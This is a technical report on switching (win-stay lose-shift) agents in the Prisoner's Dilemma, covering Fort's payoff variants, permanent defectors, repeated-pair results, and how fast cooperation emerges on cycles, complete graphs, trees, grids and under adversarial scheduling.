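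### The 24 payoff sets

Fort also gave the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1 to R, S, T and P in all 24 possible orders. Only the standard order is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The others show how much depends on the updating rule, because the two rules share the same estimate and still disagree widely:

| Payoffs (R,S,T,P) | Average p under rule A | Average p under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0,5,1), standard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
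| (5,3,0,1) | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| (5,0,3,1) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| (5,3,1,0) | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| (5,1,3,0) | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| (3,5,0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3,5,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3,1,5,0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1,0,3,5) | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| (0,1,3,5) | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| (0,1,5,3) | 0.56 | 0 |
| (1,0,5,3) | 0.50 | 0 |

The other twelve sets finish between 0.48 and 0.51 under rule A and at 0.5 under rule B.

The rule B results can be checked by symmetry. Exchanging R with P and S with T only swaps the names of the two actions, so it must change an average of c into 1 − c. For example, (5,3,0,1) gives 0.72 and its mirror image (1,0,3,5) gives 0.28. The same check reveals a misprint in Fort's text, which assigns 0.62 to (3,5,1,0), a set that it also lists at 1. The value belongs to (5,3,1,0), the mirror image of (0,1,3,5). Rule A has no such symmetry, because a good payoff always raises p, whichever action earned it.

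Small changes in the payoffs can have large effects. Under rule B, cooperation stays at 0.38 with payoffs (0,1,3,5), although mutual cooperation has a payoff of 0, because defectors who expect close to 5 are disappointed with 3. Cooperation disappears if T and P are exchanged to give (0,1,5,3). The estimate then never exceeds 3, so defectors are always satisfied and only cooperators ever revise.

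### Why a high reward can reduce cooperation

Under rule A, the payoffs (5,3,0,1) produce the lowest average of all 24 sets, even though mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting whatever the partner does.

Fort's explanation is that a high reward makes agents expect too much. The estimate for these payoffs is 1 + p + 3p², which exceeds 3 when p is above 2/3. An agent with p = 0.9 expects 4.33. If it cooperates and its partner defects, it earns 3, which is more than any defector can get, but it counts this as failure and lowers p. With (3,5,0,1), where the reward is 3, no agent expects more than 3, so cooperating never counts as failure.

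This explains why agents leave the top of the scale, but not why they stay near the bottom. An agent with a low p usually defects, earns 0 or 1, and is disappointed. Under rule A, disappointed agents cooperate less, so failed defections lead to more defection. Under rule B, they cooperate more. An agent under rule B can only move up when p is below 2/3, and recalculating the resting point gives 0.716, close to the reported 0.72. The high reward raises expectations equally under both rules, so the response to a failed defection is responsible for ruining cooperation under rule A.

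The reported 0.11 is doubtful. For these payoffs, when an agent's p is below 2/3, it rises with probability p and falls with probability 1−p, so it doesn't change on average. Above 2/3, p falls on average. An agent with p close to 0 hardly ever cooperates, so its p hardly ever rises. A theorem by Ladjimi and Peigné for this kind of process suggests that every agent's p should eventually fall to 0, although the theorem strictly requires the probabilities of rising and falling to vary smoothly with p, and here they jump at 2/3.

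The simulation probably stopped at 0.11 because of rounding. A computer working in single precision, with about seven significant digits, stores 1 + p + 3p² as exactly 1 once p is below about 0.00000006. A payoff of 1 then equals the estimate and counts as good, so the agent jumps to a random point between 0 and 1. Adding this effect to the calculation gives an average of 0.11 for (5,3,0,1) and 0.22 for (5,0,3,1), matching the reported values. In double precision, the first average would be about 0.05.

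Rounding probably also explains the full cooperation reported for (3,5,0,1) under rule A. There an agent at any level rises with probability p and falls with probability 1−p. Ladjimi and Peigné prove that such a process ends at 1 with probability equal to its starting value, and otherwise at 0, so the average should stay at 0.5. In a computer, however, agents that come close enough to 0 move away from it again, while those that reach 1 stay there. The preprint's general conclusion, that cooperation survives for all 24 payoff sets, therefore depends partly on how the computer stores numbers. For the standard payoffs, the effect adds only about 0.01 over 200,000 encounters when the population starts at 0.5.

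### Other Prisoner's Dilemmas

Fort finds that under rule B, every Prisoner's Dilemma leads to a cooperation level of either 0.5 or 0. Cooperation disappears if the estimate equals P at some value of p above 0. Under the usual condition 2R > S + T, this happens when S + T < 2P, meaning that two defectors together earn more than an exploiter and its victim.

The two-action rule needed only the weaker condition R + S + T > 3P. For the payoffs (4,0,5,2.9), the previous section showed that the two-action rule gives a cooperation level of one half, but rule B gives 0. An agent with p below about 0.42 expects slightly less than 2.9, so mutual defection satisfies it and it never raises p, while every exploitation lowers p further. With the same R, S and T, cooperation survives under rule B only if P is at most 2.5, whereas under the two-action rule it survives for any P below 3.

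Under rule A, the same payoffs have the opposite effect. The payoff for mutual defection is high enough to satisfy agents with a low p, and satisfied agents raise p. Each such encounter therefore increases the expected average p, and the population moves towards full cooperation.

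## Permanent defectors and competition between rules

So far, switching agents have only met each other. Even when a population starts with no cooperators, its defectors switch to cooperation after one poor payoff, which a permanent defector never does. The abstract of Fort's 2003 paper describes the cooperation of switching agents as "resistant to 'always D' strategy", where D stands for defection. This is true in that switching agents keep cooperating half the time however many permanent defectors join them. But permanent defectors earn more than switching agents, so the claim fails once agents can choose their rule.

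### Fort and Viola's mixture

Fort and Viola create permanent defectors by giving some agents different payoffs. Most of the population uses the standard payoffs, but a fraction d, which they call "antisocial", uses (1,0,5,3). An antisocial agent that cooperates earns 1 or 0, both below the mean of 2.25, so it switches to defection after its first game. It then earns 5 or 3, both above the mean, so it keeps defecting. The two types play different games without knowing it, which Fort and Viola consider fairly close to real life.

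They then balance the flows as before. New cooperators come only from normal agents in pairs of defectors, in proportion to (1−d)(1−c)². Losses come from cooperators who meet a defector, c(1−c), and from antisocial cooperators who meet another cooperator, dc². Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

c = [3 − 2d − √(1 + 4d − 4d²)] / [4(1 − d)].

The formula gives a cooperation level of 0.45 when a tenth of the population is antisocial and 0.29 when half is. The equation printed just before it has a sign error (+c should be −c), but the solution is correct.

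### The balance with fixed types

Fort and Viola use the same c for both types in their formula, so they assume that antisocial agents cooperate as often as normal ones. They justify the term dc² by pointing to antisocial agents who started as cooperators and have not played yet, but hardly any such agents remain after a few games per agent.

The following calculation, made for this report, keeps the types separate. Let x be the share of switching agents who cooperate. Permanent defectors never do, so c = (1−d)x. A switching agent changes its action whenever its partner defects, which happens with probability 1−c whatever the agent itself has just played. The flow out of cooperation is therefore x(1−c) and the flow back is (1−x)(1−c). These are equal only when x = 1/2, so

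c = (1−d)/2.

| Fraction d of permanent defectors | c in Fort and Viola's formula | c with fixed types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The published formula would be exact if agents had no lasting type and each reacted as an antisocial agent in a random fraction d of its games. With fixed types, a population of 1,000 that is half antisocial should have about 250 cooperators, but the formula gives 293. Fort and Viola report that their simulations agree completely with the formula. Chance could not produce a gap that large in an average over many runs, so their program probably chose agents' types again at each encounter.

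The corrected balance is also evidence against their account of the mechanism. They write that once defectors exceed half the population, the rule punishes defection more than cooperation and so pushes agents back towards cooperating. When d is 0.5, three quarters of the population defects, yet the switching agents still divide evenly between the two actions. They cooperate no more and no less than they would without permanent defectors, but they switch more often, after 75% of their games instead of 50%. A switching agent surrounded almost entirely by permanent defectors would alternate between cooperating and defecting.

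The graded models differ greatly in how they respond to permanent defectors. Under rule B, every other agent's probability of cooperating moves towards one half on average, so c is again (1−d)/2. Fort and Viola's graded version has the same resting point. Under rule A, an agent moves on average halfway towards its partner's probability, which is always 0 for a permanent defector. Rounding aside, any permanent defectors therefore drive the average among the other agents towards zero, at a rate of d/2 per game. With 10% permanent defectors, the average halves about every 14 games. A single permanent defector in a population of 1,000 would halve it in roughly 1,400 games per agent.

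### Other mixtures

Fort had suggested earlier that a mixture of agents playing different Prisoner's Dilemmas could produce any level of cooperation between 0 and one half. One such mixture combines the standard payoffs, which on their own lead to one half, with (4,0,5,3), which on their own lead to 0. An agent with the second set cooperates until it first meets a defector, then defects permanently because both 5 and 3 satisfy it. In the long run these agents are permanent defectors, so c = (1−d)/2 applies again, with d as their share of the population. Fort's suggestion is therefore right, since varying d from 0 to 1 takes c from one half to 0.

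Adding agents who cooperate more than half the time can raise the level above one half. The simplest case is a permanent cooperator, such as an agent with the payoffs (3,5,0,1), which is satisfied whenever it cooperates and dissatisfied whenever it defects. If a fraction a of the population is of this type, the switching agents still settle at one half and

c = (1 + a − d)/2,

so one permanent cooperator exactly offsets one permanent defector. Fort and Viola are thus also right that a suitable mixture can reach any level at all. They have in mind an engineer who wants a device to run at a chosen level of cooperation.

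### Who earns more

Agents' earnings can be compared only if they are on the same scale. We therefore assume that all agents earn the standard payoffs, and that the other payoff sets determine only how the agents that have them react.

As in the baseline, defecting earns an average of 1 + 4c per game and cooperating earns 3c. A switching agent does each half the time, so it averages (1 + 7c)/2. A permanent defector therefore earns (1 + c)/2 more, which is positive at every level of cooperation. In a population of switching agents, a lone defector earns 3.0 per game and the switching agents earn 2.25.

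This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. With random partners, an agent's action has no effect on whether its next partner cooperates, so in any Prisoner's Dilemma an agent earns more the less it cooperates. Fort raised the question of whether "mutants inclined to D can invade" a population of ordinary agents, and left it open. He proposed the payoffs (1,0,3,5) for agents inclined to defect and (5,3,0,1) for agents inclined to cooperate. Here is how each would do as the only one of its type among two-action switching agents:

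| Payoffs the lone agent reacts to | How often it cooperates | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,5,3), permanent defector | Never | 3.00 |
| (1,0,3,5), inclined to defect | 1/3 of games | 2.50 |
| (3,0,5,1), ordinary switching agent | 1/2 of games | 2.25 |
| (5,3,0,1), inclined to cooperate | 2/3 of games | 2.00 |
| (3,5,0,1), permanent cooperator | Always | 1.50 |

If agents could copy the rule of someone who earned more, the answer to Fort's question would therefore be yes. If rules spread according to the replicator equation, and slowly enough that half of the switching agents are always cooperating, the fraction d of permanent defectors grows at the rate d(1−d)(3−d)/4. Starting from 1%, it reaches 50% after about 6.5 units of time and 99% after about 15. In the baseline without switching, it reaches the same levels after 2.5 and 6.6 units, so switching delays the collapse of cooperation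 but does not prevent it.

Permanent defectors also reduce their own payoff as they spread. Each earns 3 − 2d, which falls below the 2.25 that everyone earned before there were any defectors once d exceeds 0.375. This is still more than the remaining switching agents earn, so no defector has a reason to return to the switching rule. In effect, the choice between the two rules is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

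### Whether the rule assumes the cooperation

An obvious objection to Fort's result is that the model assumes a tendency to cooperate and shows how much cooperation follows, without explaining why selfish agents cooperate. The agents are supposed to be selfish, but each must follow a rule that makes it cooperate half the time. An agent that could drop the rule would gain 0.75 a game by always defecting.

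Fort largely accepts this. He writes in the 2003 paper that his problem "is different from that of the evolution of cooperation", because no strategies compete. All agents follow one rule, and only their actions adapt. He adds that tit-for-tat would be a trivial choice here, since everyone would start by cooperating and never stop.

I think the objection is correct about what the model can explain, but the result is not trivial. The switching rule contains no general instruction to cooperate, yet cooperation reaches one half even when nobody cooperates at the start. This is useful to know about any population whose rule is fixed, for instance because a designer built it into a device. It is also unclear how Fort's agents would copy a better rule. A switching agent that happens to be defecting looks exactly like a permanent defector, and telling them apart takes several observations of the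 same agent, which memoryless agents cannot make. Rules could still compete by inheritance, with agents that earn higher payoffs leaving more offspring. The switching rule would lose that competition, so in a mixed population something outside the model has to maintain it.

### Why repeated pairs are different

The switching rule does much better when the same two agents keep playing each other. Nowak and Sigmund (1988) give the general reason in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cooperation can be in a player's own interest if there is always some chance of another encounter. If both players know the number of encounters in advance, defection remains the best option. They will defect in the last encounter, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter.

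Five years later, the same two researchers let a large variety of strategies compete under mutation and selection. In a 1993 paper in *Nature*, they report that win-stay lose-shift was unexpectedly successful and attribute this to two advantages over tit-for-tat.

Switching agents have two advantages. First, they correct mistakes. If one of two cooperating switching agents defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting against each other until another mistake occurred. Second, switching agents exploit unconditional cooperators. Once a switching agent defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread through a population of switching agents and make it vulnerable to defectors.

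Permanent defectors are still a problem for the exact rule. A switching agent paired with one alternates between cooperating and defecting, so it earns 0 and 1 in turn, while the defector earns 5 and 1. The defector's average is 3, the same as each switching agent earns when two of them cooperate. The averages are equal because the standard payoffs satisfy 2R = T + P. If 2R were larger than T + P, a lone defector would earn less than the switching agents around it.

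Occasional mistakes break the tie in the defector's favour. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, calculated the average payoffs when agents play the wrong action once in a thousand rounds:

| | Against a switching agent | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Switching agent earns** | 2.995 | 0.504 |
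| **Permanent defector earns** | 2.999 | 1.003 |

The defector does better in both columns, so it takes over from any starting mixture, even in repeated pairs.

This reverses if a switching agent cooperates after mutual defection only with probability x. Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) call this less forgiving rule Rational Pavlov in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle*. A permanent defector now waits longer for each payoff of 5, so its average payoff falls to (1 + 5x)/(1 + x), which is below 3 for every x below 1. Two switching agents still earn 3 from each other if mistakes are rare enough to ignore.

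The same change does not rescue the rule when partners are random. With x = 2/3, the flow balance gives c = 0.4, and the payoffs compare as follows:

| Probability x of cooperating after mutual defection | Partners | Switching agents earn from each other | A lone permanent defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same each time | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Random | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 2/3 | Same each time | 3.00 | 2.60 |
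| 2/3 | Random | 2.04 | 2.60 |

The permanent defector earns the same in fixed pairs as in a mixed population, but the switching agents do better against each other in fixed pairs. Two switching agents who stay together settle into mutual cooperation, and any defection stays within the pair. In a mixed population, a switching agent that has just met a defector defects against a stranger, who then defects against someone else, so the switching agents never stop defecting against each other.

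Resisting defectors is also easier than displacing them. In repeated pairs, a lone switching agent with x = 2/3 earns 0.6 a round among permanent defectors, who earn 1 from each other. By this report's calculation, the less forgiving rule spreads only if its share of the population is already above x/(2−x), which is one half for x = 2/3 and 82% for x = 0.9. Other strategies can help it spread by invading first, though. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) found that tit-for-tat can invade a population of permanent defectors.

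Unakafov and colleagues ran 80 simulations of a billion generations each, in which randomly generated strategies competed in repeated two-player games. The switching rule, win-stay lose-shift, did much better than the others. They counted a strategy as win-stay lose-shift if it cooperated after mutual defection with a probability of at least 2/3. When players could not see each other's current choice, such strategies made up 62.9% of the population over time, a forgiving form of tit-for-tat 36.5%, and permanent defectors 0.1%.

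That success depends on the payoffs. Baek and colleagues used a game in which a cooperator gives its partner a benefit of 1 at a cost to itself. The exact switching rule holds out against permanent defectors only when that cost is below one half, which is equivalent to 2R > T + P. In one low-cost example, the switching rule was the most common strategy at 26.0%, compared with 10.9% for permanent defection. In a high-cost example, permanent defection was more common, at 26.6% to the switching rule's 7.8%.

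They also found that the less forgiving versions do not last forever. A version with a slightly higher x recovers from mistakes faster, so it earns a little more against copies of itself and can replace the one before it. Each new version is easier for permanent defectors to exploit, and after enough replacements the defectors can return.

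## How long a population takes to reach full cooperation

In a large mixed population of switching agents, about half the agents cooperate until a chance fluctuation makes everyone cooperate at once. After that, nobody changes action again. How long this takes depends mostly on who can meet whom. A thousand agents need roughly 20,000 encounters if they are arranged in a ring and play only the agents on either side, but more than 10^180 if they meet at random.

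### Why full cooperation is the only end state

Each agent is a point on a graph, and a line, called an edge, joins any two agents who can play each other. At each step, two agents joined by a randomly chosen edge play one game and apply the switching rule, which turns a mixed pair into two defectors and two defectors into two cooperators. Random mixing corresponds to the complete graph, in which an edge joins every pair.

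Full cooperation is an absorbing state because encounters between cooperators change nothing. It is the only absorbing state on a connected graph, where a path of edges links every pair of agents. Any defector on such a graph has at least one neighbour. If that neighbour also defects, one encounter turns both into cooperators. If the neighbour cooperates, a first encounter makes both defect and a second makes both cooperate. Either way, at most two encounters reduce the number of defectors by at least one, so a population of n agents is never more than 2n encounters from full cooperation. On a graph with m edges, the right sequence occurs with a probability of at least 1/m^(2n) in every stretch of 2n encounters. This bound is tiny, but it is the same for every stretch, so the population is certain to reach full cooperation eventually.

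Bournez, Chalopin and colleagues (2009) make the same point in *Population Protocols that Correspond to Symmetric Games* about networks of very simple devices that interact in pairs, such as sensors attached to a flock of birds. They note that the graph need not be connected, as long as every agent has a neighbour.

The argument assumes that every agent follows the switching rule. A single permanent defector removes the absorbing state, because its neighbours keep meeting a defector.

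### From three agents to a thousand

Two agents reach full cooperation in at most two encounters. Three agents who meet at random need about ten, and this case is small enough to work out in full.

Suppose two of the three defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and everyone then cooperates. Otherwise one of them meets the cooperator, which leaves three defectors. The next encounter turns two of these into cooperators and leaves one defector. That defector takes part in two encounters out of three, so after 1.5 encounters on average it has turned someone else, and there are two defectors again. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the expected numbers of encounters from one, two and three defectors, then

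E₁ = 1.5 + E₂, E₂ = 1 + (2/3)E₃, E₃ = 1 + E₁.

The solution is E₁ = 9.5, E₂ = 8 and E₃ = 10.5. Starting with two defectors is quicker than starting with one, because the last step to full cooperation is always a meeting of two defectors.

For n agents with k defectors, the probabilities are:

| Pair that meets | Probability | Defectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | k(k−1)/(n(n−1)) | k − 2 |
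| One of each | 2k(n−k)/(n(n−1)) | k + 1 |
| Two cooperators | (n−k)(n−k−1)/(n(n−1)) | k |

On average an encounter changes the number of defectors by 2k(n + 1 − 2k)/(n(n−1)). This is positive whenever k is below (n+1)/2, so the population has to move against the average trend all the way from one half to zero. The same method as for three agents gives the expected wait from full defection:

| Agents | Expected encounters | Games per agent |
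|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 518 | 104 |
| 20 | 47,700 | 4,770 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10^19 | about 8 × 10^17 |

(The first three rows are exact apart from rounding. The last extrapolates from the growth rate below.)

Each extra agent eventually multiplies the wait by about 1.52. To see where this comes from, let y be the share of defectors and solve

2(1−y)z + y/z² = 2 − y

for the root z that is below 1 when y is below one half. This root is roughly the factor by which the chance shrinks each time the number of defectors falls by one more. At y = 1/4, for example, z is 1/2, so every further drop of one defector is half as likely as the last. Multiplying these factors together from y = 1/2 down to y = 0 gives a chance of about 1/1.52^n. For the 1,000 agents in Fort's simulations, the wait is more than 10^180 encounters, while his longest runs lasted a million. For practical purposes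 he was right to treat one half as the final level.

### What one mistake does

Suppose a mixed population of 1,000 has reached full cooperation, and one agent defects by mistake. Its next partner switches to defection too. Defection stops spreading at this point only if these two meet each other before either meets a cooperator. They form one pair, and 1,996 other pairs contain exactly one of them, so the chance is 1 in 1,997. The defectors almost always multiply instead. After about nine games per agent they make up 45% of the population, and the wait for full cooperation starts again.

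In a ring, the two defectors are neighbours. Only three edges touch them, the one between them and one on either side, so the chance of immediate repair is 1 in 3 however large the population is.

### Co-learning and Kittock's conjectures

The question of speed came from artificial intelligence research in the 1990s. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz wanted to know whether programs or robots could settle on shared conventions without a central authority. They called the process co-learning, because each agent adapts to others that are adapting at the same time. In *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), they studied a rule they named highest cumulative reward. An agent adds up what each action earned over its last m encounters and switches if the other action has the higher total.

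If m is 1, the action that the agent did not just play has a total of 0, so the agent switches exactly when its latest payoff is negative. This is the switching rule with a reference payoff of 0. The choice of zero matters, as the choice of reference payoff did for Fort's agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 1, S = −3, T = 3 and P = −2. Adding 3 to every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, but no payoff is then negative, so no agent with m = 1 ever switches. Shoham and Tennenholtz admit in a footnote that some readers may find this dependence on the sign of the payoffs jarring.

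The rule provably leads everyone to cooperate eventually, although the proof assumes a memory longer than the number of agents. No rule based only on an agent's own history can provably take fewer than order n log n encounters, where n is the number of agents, because an agent that starts as a defector must play at least once before it can change, and random pairing takes a while to reach the last few agents. With 1,000 agents, everyone has played after about 3,700 encounters.

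Shoham and Tennenholtz's simulations came close to this limit in a coordination game, where agents only have to choose the same action as each other. Agents agreed more often if they wiped their memory whenever they changed action. With 100 agents, more than 85% agreed within 800 encounters in 3,298 of 4,000 trials, compared with 3,010 if they remembered everything. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shoham and Tennenholtz found the rule so slow that it was "useless for most practical applications".

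James Kittock then asked whether the problem was that every agent could meet every other. In *The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions* (1994), he simulated societies in which agents could meet only some of the others. Dyer and Mohanaraj describe related simulations by Kittock that used the exact switching rule. In these, the time to full cooperation appeared to grow polynomially with the number of agents on a cycle (the ring described above) and exponentially on a complete graph.

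Dyer, Goldberg and colleagues (2000) proved both of Kittock's conjectures in *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. On a cycle, the time is at most of order n log n, which matches the lower limit up to a constant factor. On a complete graph, it is at least of order 1.1^n, a lower bound well below the 1.52^n calculated above.

With the switching rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, full connection makes the population slow to reach cooperation. In coordination, by contrast, a fully connected population does well, and Delgado (2002) treats it as the standard of efficiency, which scale-free graphs, where a few agents have very many links, also meet.

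### Why a cycle is fast

On a cycle, defectors form unbroken runs. A run of ℓ defectors has ℓ − 1 edges inside it and one at each end. An encounter on an inside edge removes two defectors, and an encounter at either end adds one. The average change in the number of defectors per encounter is therefore

[2 − 2(ℓ−1)]/n = (4 − 2ℓ)/n.

Runs of three or more defectors shrink on average, because a longer run has more inside edges but still only two ends. Pairs stay the same size on average. A lone defector can only grow into a pair, so counting defectors is not enough to prove that they die out.

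Dyer and Mohanaraj avoid this problem in a simplified version of the earlier proof by giving each run a weight that depends on its length. A lone defector weighs slightly more than a pair, so the total weight falls when a lone defector grows into a pair. With suitable weights for the longer runs, each encounter reduces the total on average by at least a fraction ω/n, where ω is a small positive constant. The total starts at n or less, so after (n/ω) log(n/ε) encounters the chance that any defector remains is at most ε.

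Istrate, Marathe and Ravi (2008), in *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, measured how long agents on a cycle take to reach full cooperation when their encounters follow a fixed order instead of a random one. For n agents, a round consisted of n encounters. With one simple order, 4 agents needed 2.5 rounds on average, 128 needed 13 and 1,024 needed 20. Each doubling of the population adds about two rounds, as expected if the number of encounters needed grows as n log n.

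### Why few links are not enough

The two results of Dyer and colleagues suggest that cooperation comes quickly when agents have few links and slowly when they have many. *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees* (Mossel and Roch, 2018, first released in 2007) showed that this is only partly right.

The result for well-connected graphs holds up. On any graph, the number of defectors grows on average if they have more than twice as many edges to cooperators as among themselves. Mossel and Roch proved that if this condition holds by a fixed margin for every group of defectors with size between α and β, the time to full cooperation is at least of order a^(β−α) for some a above 1. This is because the number of defectors has to fall from β to α against the trend, and each step down reduces the chance of success by a roughly constant factor.

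The condition can hold even when each agent has few links. Suppose everyone has five neighbours chosen at random. A fairly small group of k defectors then has at most about k edges inside it. Each of these uses two of the group's 5k links, so at least about 3k edges go to cooperators, which is well over 2k. With four neighbours each, only about 2k edges would be left, too few for the theorem to apply.

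Trees, which are graphs without loops, give the surprising result. A tree has one edge fewer than a cycle with the same number of agents, so it is even more sparsely connected. One example is a star, in which one hub plays all the other agents (the leaves) and the leaves never play each other. While the hub defects, every encounter reverses the action of one randomly chosen leaf. If the leaf was defecting, both it and the hub become cooperators, and the hub cooperates until it next meets a defecting leaf, when it returns to defecting. If the leaf was cooperating, it becomes a defector and the hub keeps defecting.

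The leaves therefore behave like coins that someone turns over one at a time at random, and the population reaches full cooperation only when every coin shows heads. Nineteen leaves have 2^19, or 524,288, possible arrangements. The expected wait from full defection is more than half a million encounters, compared with about 47,700 in a fully connected population of 20.

In a star, however, the hub's number of links grows with the population. Mossel and Roch built a slow tree in which nobody has more than a fixed number d of links by joining many stars into a "caterpillar", a line of hubs that each have their own leaves. They count a star as defecting if at least a quarter of its leaves defect. A defecting star nearly always stays that way for a long period, during which it has a small chance of spreading defection to a neighbouring star. Over many such periods, it almost certainly does so.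 If a star clears itself of defection, a neighbour soon reinfects it. The whole caterpillar reaches full cooperation only if all its stars clear at about the same time, and the wait for this is exponential in the number of stars.

Defectors disappear only by meeting each other. On a cycle, a defector's victims, who become defectors themselves, end up next to it and next to one another, so they soon meet. On a star, the victims are leaves, which can never meet each other. The time to full cooperation therefore depends more here on how the links are arranged than on how many there are.

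The proof needs enormous hubs, so it does not show whether ordinary trees are slow. One of its inequalities, 2d^100 × 2^(−d/30) ≤ 2^(−d/31), holds only once d reaches about 1.9 million, though the proof was probably not meant to keep d small. The paper leaves open whether every tree with large enough hubs is slow, and whether lines, cycles and close variants are the only fast graphs.

### Two-dimensional grids

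None of these theorems covers a square grid. The result on well-connected graphs does not apply because compact blocks of defectors have too few edges to the outside. A 3 by 3 block has 12 edges inside and 12 leading out, so it shrinks on average.

A rough calculation still suggests that large grids are slow. Suppose that every agent has z neighbours. Let q be the probability that a defector's neighbour defects, and u the probability that a cooperator's neighbour does. The number of defectors holds steady when edges between a defector and a cooperator are twice as common as edges between two defectors, which means that q = 1/2. The number of edges between two defectors must hold steady too. If we treat an agent's neighbours as independent of each other once its own action is known, this requires

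2[1 + (z−1)u] = 1 + 2(z−1)q.

Together the two conditions give a defecting share of (z−2)/(2z−3). This is 0 for a cycle (z = 2), 40% for a grid with four neighbours and 46% with eight, and it approaches one half as z grows. The value for the cycle agrees with the theorem. If the value for the grid is roughly right, a large grid would hold about 60% cooperators and reach full cooperation only through a rare fluctuation, much like a mixed population. But the calculation ignores larger clusters, so it is not a proof. It also applies only to agents that react after each game, not to lattice models in which agents first add up their payoffs from all their neighbours.

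### Less forgiving agents

Rational Pavlov, the less forgiving rule that cooperates after mutual defection only with probability x, resists permanent defectors in repeated pairs but slows the spread of cooperation. On a cycle, an encounter inside a run of defectors removes 2x defectors on average instead of two, so a run shrinks only if it is longer than 1 + 1/x. That means at least three defectors at x = 1 and at least twelve at x = 0.1.

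Dyer and Mohanaraj proved that a cycle still reaches full cooperation in order n log n encounters if x is at least 0.870. They also proved that reaching it from full defection takes exponential time if x is small enough, but they do not say how small. Cooperators then form only short runs. The probability that a run of length ℓ starts at a given place is below a constant times 1/(1 + x³)^ℓ, and full cooperation would first require a run covering a quarter of the cycle.

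The figure of 0.870 probably reflects the limits of the proof more than those of the rule. In simulations that started from full defection and stopped after 43 million encounters, the time to full cooperation rose sharply as x fell from 0.6 to 0.5. For smaller x, the cycle usually had not reached full cooperation when the runs stopped, and the share of cooperators at that point was close to x.

At x = 0, mutual defection never ends, and even one defector eventually turns the whole cycle to defection. The run of defectors grows only when an encounter falls at one of its two ends, which happens in about 2 of every n encounters. Defection therefore takes about n(n−1)/2 encounters to spread to every agent, or about half a million for 1,000 agents.

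Dyer and Mohanaraj recommend the lowest x that still gives fast cooperation, and suggest 0.870 as a safe choice. That value gives an agent only slight protection against a permanent defector, which would average 2.86 a round against it in a repeated pair, compared with the 3 that two such agents earn from each other. An x of 0.65 would lower the defector's average to 2.58, and the simulations suggest that cooperation would still come fairly quickly.

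### When an adversary chooses the order of play

All these results assume that the agents who play next are picked at random. Istrate and colleagues asked what happens if an adversary who wants to prevent full cooperation picks them instead.

If the adversary can choose both players, it can prevent full cooperation on any connected graph with at least two edges, provided the population does not start one step away from it. The adversary does this by repeating a sequence of edges in which each edge shares exactly one agent with the next. In the last state before full cooperation, two neighbours defect and everyone else cooperates. If those two are about to play each other, exactly one of them has just played a third agent. Two agents who have just played always have the same action, so the third agent would also have to be a defector, which contradicts there being only two. The sequence can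 include every edge and use none more than twice per cycle.

A stricter adversary, which must use each edge exactly once per round in a fixed order, can still block cooperation on many graphs, including every connected graph with a loop of four or more agents. A line of six agents is an exception. Istrate and colleagues checked by computer that it reaches full cooperation whatever the order. (They mention 720 orders, but a line of six has five edges and so only 120.)

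The adversary loses most of its power if it can choose only one player and that player's partner is drawn at random from the player's neighbours. If it calls on every agent once per round in a fixed order, the population reaches full cooperation with probability 1 whenever everyone has a neighbour. The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the whole population can be split into neighbouring pairs. In any round, there is some chance that every agent draws its partner from that division. Each pair then plays twice, which is enough to make both cooperate.

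An adversary that watches the game and adapts can still keep a small population from ever reaching full cooperation. Suppose there are three agents, all defecting, and any two can meet. The adversary picks any one of them, and that agent and its partner switch to cooperation. It then picks the remaining defector, whose partner switches back to defection. Finally, it picks the last cooperator, who must meet a defector, and all three defect again.

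On large random graphs with enough links to leave nobody isolated, this kind of adversary almost always fails to prevent full cooperation, as long as it cannot ignore any agent for too long. But full cooperation is not guaranteed to arrive quickly. For an adversary that picks one player in a fixed order, the proven upper limit on the expected time is exponential in the number of agents, and Istrate and colleagues could not prove that convergence remains fast even on a cycle.

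## Switching after a poor payoff on a lattice

On a lattice, an agent usually plays all its neighbours before it reconsiders its action, so it reacts to its total payoff instead of the payoff from a single game. Fort and Viola studied such switching agents in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, where each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states.

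### The rule and its thresholds

Fort and Viola set R = 1, P = −1, T = τ and S = −τ, where τ is greater than 1. These payoffs satisfy both conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their mean, 0, is the reference payoff. Each agent plays either its four nearest neighbours or all eight surrounding ones, and adds up its payoffs. It changes its action if the total is negative and keeps it if the total is positive. If the total is 0, it changes with probability one half.

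With four neighbours, the totals are:

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4τ |
| 3 | 3 − τ | 3τ − 1 |
| 2 | 2 − 2τ | 2τ − 2 |
| 1 | 1 − 3τ | τ − 3 |
| 0 | −4τ | −4 |

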